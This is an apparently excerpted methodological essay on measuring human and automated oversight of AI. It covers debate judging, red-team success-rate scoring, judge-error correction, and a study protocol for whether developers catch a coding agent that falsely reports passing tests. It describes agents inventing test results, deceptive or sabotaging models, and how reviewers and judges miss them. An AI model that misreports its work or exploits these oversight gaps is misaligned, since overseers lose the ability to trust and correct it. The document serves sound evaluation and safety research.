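A good score in a two-answer debate shows that a judge can recognize the better case when someone argues for each answer. A person given a single wrong answer doesn't see the right one or hear anyone argue for it, so they have to doubt the answer, work out what else might be true, and find the evidence. Even in human consultancies, where judges could see the right answer on the screen, Michael and colleagues traced 52% of mistakes to judges who failed to get key evidence out of an expert defending the wrong answer.

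Defenders of the two-answer design can reply that it isolates what debate contributes. Debate and consultancy offered the same kind of choice, so the difference between 74% and 84% can't come from the number of options. Judges couldn't rely on general knowledge, since the stories were fictional. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score only 50%, because the consultant was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this design tests right and wrong advice equally well. Their own model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, which left fewer errors for people to catch.

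Debate is also meant for training AI systems. If training rewards whichever debater the judge prefers, the judge's job is to choose between two sides, so forced choice is a realistic test.

These replies justify comparing debate with consultancy, but they don't show how well people would catch a wrong answer from a system they have good reason to trust. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method beat open consultancy with a leading model. The obvious next experiment would let a strong model choose its own answer, add a capable opponent for half of the judges, and compare how often each group rejects wrong answers and right ones.

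A second AI can turn a single answer into a debate by arguing against it, without proposing an answer of its own. For example, when an agent reports that all tests pass, the second AI could argue that the tests never ran and quote the log. One side must be right, because the tests either ran or didn't. If the debate were between two explanations for a crash, both could be wrong, and a judge without a "neither" option would then have to endorse a wrong one.

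In real work, a debater who must always object will usually be wrong. Suppose 5% of reports are false, and the judge sides with the correct debater 84% of the time whether the report is true or false. Out of 1,000 reports, the judge would catch 42 of the 50 false ones and wrongly reject 152 true ones. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, should prevent many of those false alarms if the critic is competent and isn't hiding the same misbehavior. Khan and colleagues caution that debate may not suit deceptive models, because the models they used were trained in ways that favored honesty.

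One proposal is to study debate judges using signal detection theory. Before choosing a winner, judges would rate the truth of each claim in the debate and say how confident they were. Testers could then calculate d′ at the level of claims and check whether judges were more confident when they were right. This would help distinguish judges who believe false claims from judges who distrust true ones, which testers can't do from the choice of winner alone. A judge's ratings wouldn't be independent, though, because a judge who catches a debater in one lie will probably doubt everything else that debater says. Testers also couldn't tell from the ratings whether a judge would notice evidence that both debaters had left out.

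## Choosing a format for red-teaming and evaluation

Testers should decide what they want to claim before choosing a format, because no single score supports every claim. The table lists a suitable format for each of five common claims, along with the figures a reader needs to check the result.

| Claim | Format | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| "People can tell these apart at all" | Paired forced choice | Share correct for each position of the target, with an interval; the score of a crude rule such as "pick the shorter one" |
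| "Reviewers will block this in use" | Yes/no verdicts during ordinary work, with rare targets and no warning | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, with counts; prevalence; what happened after a flag |
| "Auditor group A beats group B" | Ratings of the same items by both groups | Each group's ROC curve and AUC; the difference, with an interval; the spread between individuals |
| "An audit would surface an unknown problem" | Free report on seeded faults of several kinds | Share of faults located and correctly named, by kind; false marks per item; time allowed; number of systems audited |
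| "This attack works better on model X than on model Y" | Verdicts under a written rule, plus severity ratings | Success rate at two or more cutoffs; attempts per task; the judge's hit and false-alarm rates on each model |

The first format can also support the opposite claim, that people can't tell the outputs apart. A low hit rate in a yes/no test could mean only that people were reluctant to say yes. But 100 correct choices in 200 pairs would put the true rate between about 43% and 57%, which rules out a d′ above about 0.25.

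If two groups' ROC curves cross, which group is better depends on how many false alarms the employer will accept. For example, one group may catch more targets at a 2% false-alarm rate while the other catches more at 20%.

Nobody can fully test the claim about unknown problems, because testers can only plant faults they have thought of. They can come closer to a full test by having several people invent faults independently and by hiding the list of faults from whoever trains the auditors.

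### Scoring red-team results

In red-teaming, testers try to draw bad behavior out of a model, and a person or program then scores the transcripts. The testers' search is open-ended, like free report. Format matters most during scoring, because the scores determine the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful.

Some red-teaming needs no success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often use red-teaming as an "existence proof". For example, one transcript of a coding agent inventing a test result shows that the agent can do this. The scoring format matters when testers compare rates.

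Suppose testers give two coding agents the same 100 jobs, each designed to tempt the agent to skip the tests and say they passed. A judge rates each final report from 1 (accurate) to 5 (an invented test result). A 3 means a misleading claim, such as "all tests pass" when the agent ran only a few of them.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reports rated 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Reports rated 3 | 0 | 30 |
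| Reports rated 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate, counting 3 or higher | 20% | 40% |
| Success rate, counting only 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Average severity | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Worse report in a random pair, splitting ties | 43% | 57% |

Agent Y looks twice as bad as Agent X with the lower cutoff and half as bad with the higher one. The pairwise figure can't replace either success rate, because it would be 50% whether both agents always misreported or neither ever did.

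Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a similar cutoff effect in real transcripts. They applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models under one attack. With one judge, which scored from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. With another, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff changed, because most scores were at the two ends of the scale.

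The choice of judge also changed which model looked weaker. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under one judge (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), but Llama 3 did under another (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). One person's labels showed little difference (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3). The first judge had missed many responses to requests for misinformation, while the second had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

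Human ratings of the same responses can also give different impressions depending on the scale and the question. OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, had people rate two models' responses to 2,000 prompts on a four-step safety scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or unsafe, the unsafe share was 15% for o3 and 10% for the newer GPT-5, a drop of a third. The share in the worst category fell by half. The raters also preferred GPT-5 when they compared the responses in pairs, but those comparisons asked about helpfulness and the balance between helpfulness and safety, so a model could win them without being safer.

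People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say something bad and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and the rest as failure. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55.

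That increase doesn't show that yes/no scoring is better. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as the same size of disagreement as a 0 against a 4, so merging neighboring ratings can raise agreement without anyone judging more carefully. Yes/no labels can be unstable too. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of user prompts got a different safe/harmful label when people annotated them again.

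The scoring method also affected what Ganguli and colleagues could conclude about model size. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program trained on people's pairwise choices scored the larger ones as harder to attack. However, those models had been rewarded during training for scoring well with the same program, which could explain some of the trend.

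A number on a scale also means little without its definition. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a 3 out of 5 means that the model partly complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) defines a 3 as noticeable but manageable harm. On that scale, a refusal and a harmless, helpful answer both get a 1, so raters marked refusals separately.

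### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors change the reported success rate in a predictable way:

reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time against two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are still 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has 90% hits and 30% false alarms on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Testers who estimate those rates from a sample of human labels can reverse the formula:

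true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The judge's errors differ between systems, so the testers need human labels for each system.

Correcting an automatic judge's results with human labels can change them substantially. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. A judge can also be accurate overall but count many failed attacks as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. One judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but about 35% of the attacks it classified as successful had failed according to those labels.

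Repeated attempts make this problem worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if a judge has a false-alarm rate f, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 50 attempts per task, a model that never misbehaves would appear to fail on about 39% of tasks.

Even with a perfect judge, testers need to report the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The study scored the new attack on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but scored the older one on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

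### A protocol for false test reports

Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers would notice when a coding agent falsely claims that the tests passed. It recruits 40 developers, and each reads 30 reports along with the code and the command log. At six minutes per report, each developer spends three hours. The company tells them only that the study concerns code review, and it gives no feedback until the end.

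The order of the stages is important, because each one gives away more than the last.

1. **Free report.** Each developer reviews ten jobs and notes any problems. For 30 of the developers, one of the ten reports is false. The other ten developers get only honest reports. Nobody gets two false reports at this stage, because a developer who found one would start looking for more.
2. **Ratings and verdicts.** The developers go back over the same ten reports and rate, from 1 to 6, how likely it is that the tests never ran. They then rate ten new reports, decide whether to block each one, and give a reason in one sentence. The number of false reports among the ten varies from two to eight and averages five, so developers can't work out how many are left.
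3. **Pairs.** Each developer sees five pairs of new reports on similar jobs and picks the false one in each pair.

Some of the honest reports should be vague, and some should cover jobs with ordinary bugs. Otherwise, developers could score well by objecting to anything messy.

Two people score the notes and the reasons without knowing which reports are false. They count a comment only if it would lead a colleague to check whether the tests ran. Such a comment on an honest report is a false alarm.

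The results might look like this:

| Stage | False reports | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Free report, fault correctly named | 9 of 30 (30%) | 11 of 370 (3%) |
| Verdict on new reports, blocked for any reason | 124 of 200 (62%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Verdict on new reports, blocked for the right reason | 108 of 200 (54%) | – |
| Pairs, false report chosen | 150 of 200 (75%) | – |

The verdicts give a d′ of about 1, which predicts 76% correct in pairs, so the developers seem to judge single reports about as well as pairs. Their main problem is that they rarely think to check the tests. The second look at the first ten reports can confirm this. Suppose 12 of the 21 developers who missed the false report rate it 4 or higher on the second look. If they also rate 24% of the honest reports that high, general suspicion would account for about 5 of the 12, and the other 7 or so had useful evidence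 that they didn't act on.

The company could therefore add a question about the tests to its review form. This would probably catch more false reports but also block more honest ones. If the developers had instead chosen correctly in 75% of pairs but blocked false and honest reports equally often, giving them honest examples for comparison would help more.

With a fixed order, practice could raise the later scores and fatigue could lower them. The testers can check for this by having another ten developers start at the second stage. The free-report result may also overstate performance in everyday work, where false reports could be much rarer.

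### When the format isn't the problem

A low score can have causes other than a poor choice of format or a lack of ability among the auditors. In their framework for human oversight, Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. They list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The examples in the table apply these preconditions to false test reports.

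| Precondition | How it could fail | Likely sign in a test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The developer gets the report but not the command log | Scores are near chance in every format and rise when the testers add the log |
| The overseer detects it | The log is there, but the developer never opens it | Free report misses the fault, and a direct question brings it out |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The developer sees no test command but assumes the tests ran elsewhere | Scores stay low after a direct question, and the stated reasons contain the mistake |
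| The overseer is able to act | The developer is suspicious but has no authority to stop the merge | Suspicion ratings are high, but few reports are blocked |
| The intervention is feasible | Rerunning the tests takes a day, and the release is tonight | Developers block reports in the test but not at work |

Changing the format helps reveal which precondition fails, but it can't supply a missing log or give a developer authority. A forced-choice test leaves most of the preconditions untested, because it directs attention to the fault and doesn't require anyone to stop anything. If forced-choice scores are near chance, testers should first find out whether an expert with the same materials could do the task.

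Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseers who handle single outputs in real time from those who watch a system over weeks and may retrain or redesign it. Verdicts suit real-time oversight, but ratings are more useful for long-term monitoring because they can show a gradual rise in suspicion before many individual reports are bad enough to block.

### How many cases are enough?

When a test has many cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for a hit rate is

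hit rate ± 1.96 × √(hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ number of targets)

In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 15.7%. The interval accounts for chance but not for differences between paid testers and ordinary users.

The formula breaks down for small tests and extreme rates. For 19 hits out of 20, it gives an impossible interval of 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, gives 76% to 99%. For a hit rate p, n targets and z = 1.96, its limits are

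[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When planning a test, assuming a hit rate near 50% is safest because the interval is widest there. A margin of error of 10 percentage points then requires about 96 targets, 5 points requires 384, and 3 points requires 1,067. Comparing two groups requires more targets. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 70% and 80%, testers need about 290 verdicts on targets from each group.

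If auditors miss nothing in n cases, testers can use the rule of three to put an upper limit of about 3/n on the true miss rate. Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a miss rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove there is no risk.

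If auditors catch all 60 seeded faults, for example, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 10 of the 60 faults were sabotage, that sample is too small for the rule, but the exact calculation shows auditors could be missing up to 26% of sabotage.

These formulas assume that cases are independent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 automated attacks succeeded against models protected by its automatic check, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the evaluation has only about 72 independent cases, and the limit is 4%. The same problem affects human ratings, such as the 82,256 that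 Ford and colleagues collected on only 726 prompts.

Verdicts from the same auditor also tend to be similar. If each auditor judges k targets and those verdicts have a correlation of r, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 + (k − 1)r). In the protocol above, each developer judges about five false reports at the second stage. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin around the 62% hit rate grows from about 7 points to 9.

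The sample size for a claim about auditing whole models is the number of models audited. Even thousands of conversations with one model show only whether the audit worked on that model. The table shows the lowest true success rate compatible, at the 95% level, with a perfect record.

| Models audited, all classified correctly | True success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
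| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even these limits are generous if the same team trained all the models in similar ways, because an audit that works on one would probably work on the rest. Testing a handful of models, as in Anthropic's blind audit of five, can show that an audit is able to catch a certain kind of saboteur, but not that audits usually catch them.

### A cheaper version

Testing in several formats adds little time, because someone who has read a report can give a verdict, a rating and a reason in under a minute. The full protocol takes 120 hours of developers' time, most of which goes into reading.

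A smaller version needs 20 developers. Each first reviews six jobs without being asked a specific question. For 15 of the developers, one of the six reports is false. Each developer then gives a verdict, a rating and a reason for ten new reports, half of them false on average. This version leaves out the paired comparisons, because the area under the ROC curve predicts how accurately people would judge them. At six minutes per report, the test takes 32 hours of developer time in total.

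The second stage gives about 100 verdicts on false reports, enough to estimate the hit rate to within about 10 points. The margin of error is somewhat wider after allowing for differences between developers. The first stage is much less precise, but it can still reveal a serious weakness. If none of the 15 developers finds the false report, the true hit rate in free report is probably below 18%.

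The pairs are worth adding if the developers do badly on single reports, because the testers then need to know whether comparison would help. The testers can skip free report if every overseer will have a checklist and the company makes no claim about faults that aren't on it.

The minimum for red-teaming takes even less work. Testers can keep the judge's original scores, report the success rate at two cutoffs, and state how many attempts each task allowed. They should also have people label a sample of transcripts from each model, including some that the judge rejected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only flagged responses because most of the others were refusals or irrelevant. This saves a lot of labeling, but it can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.
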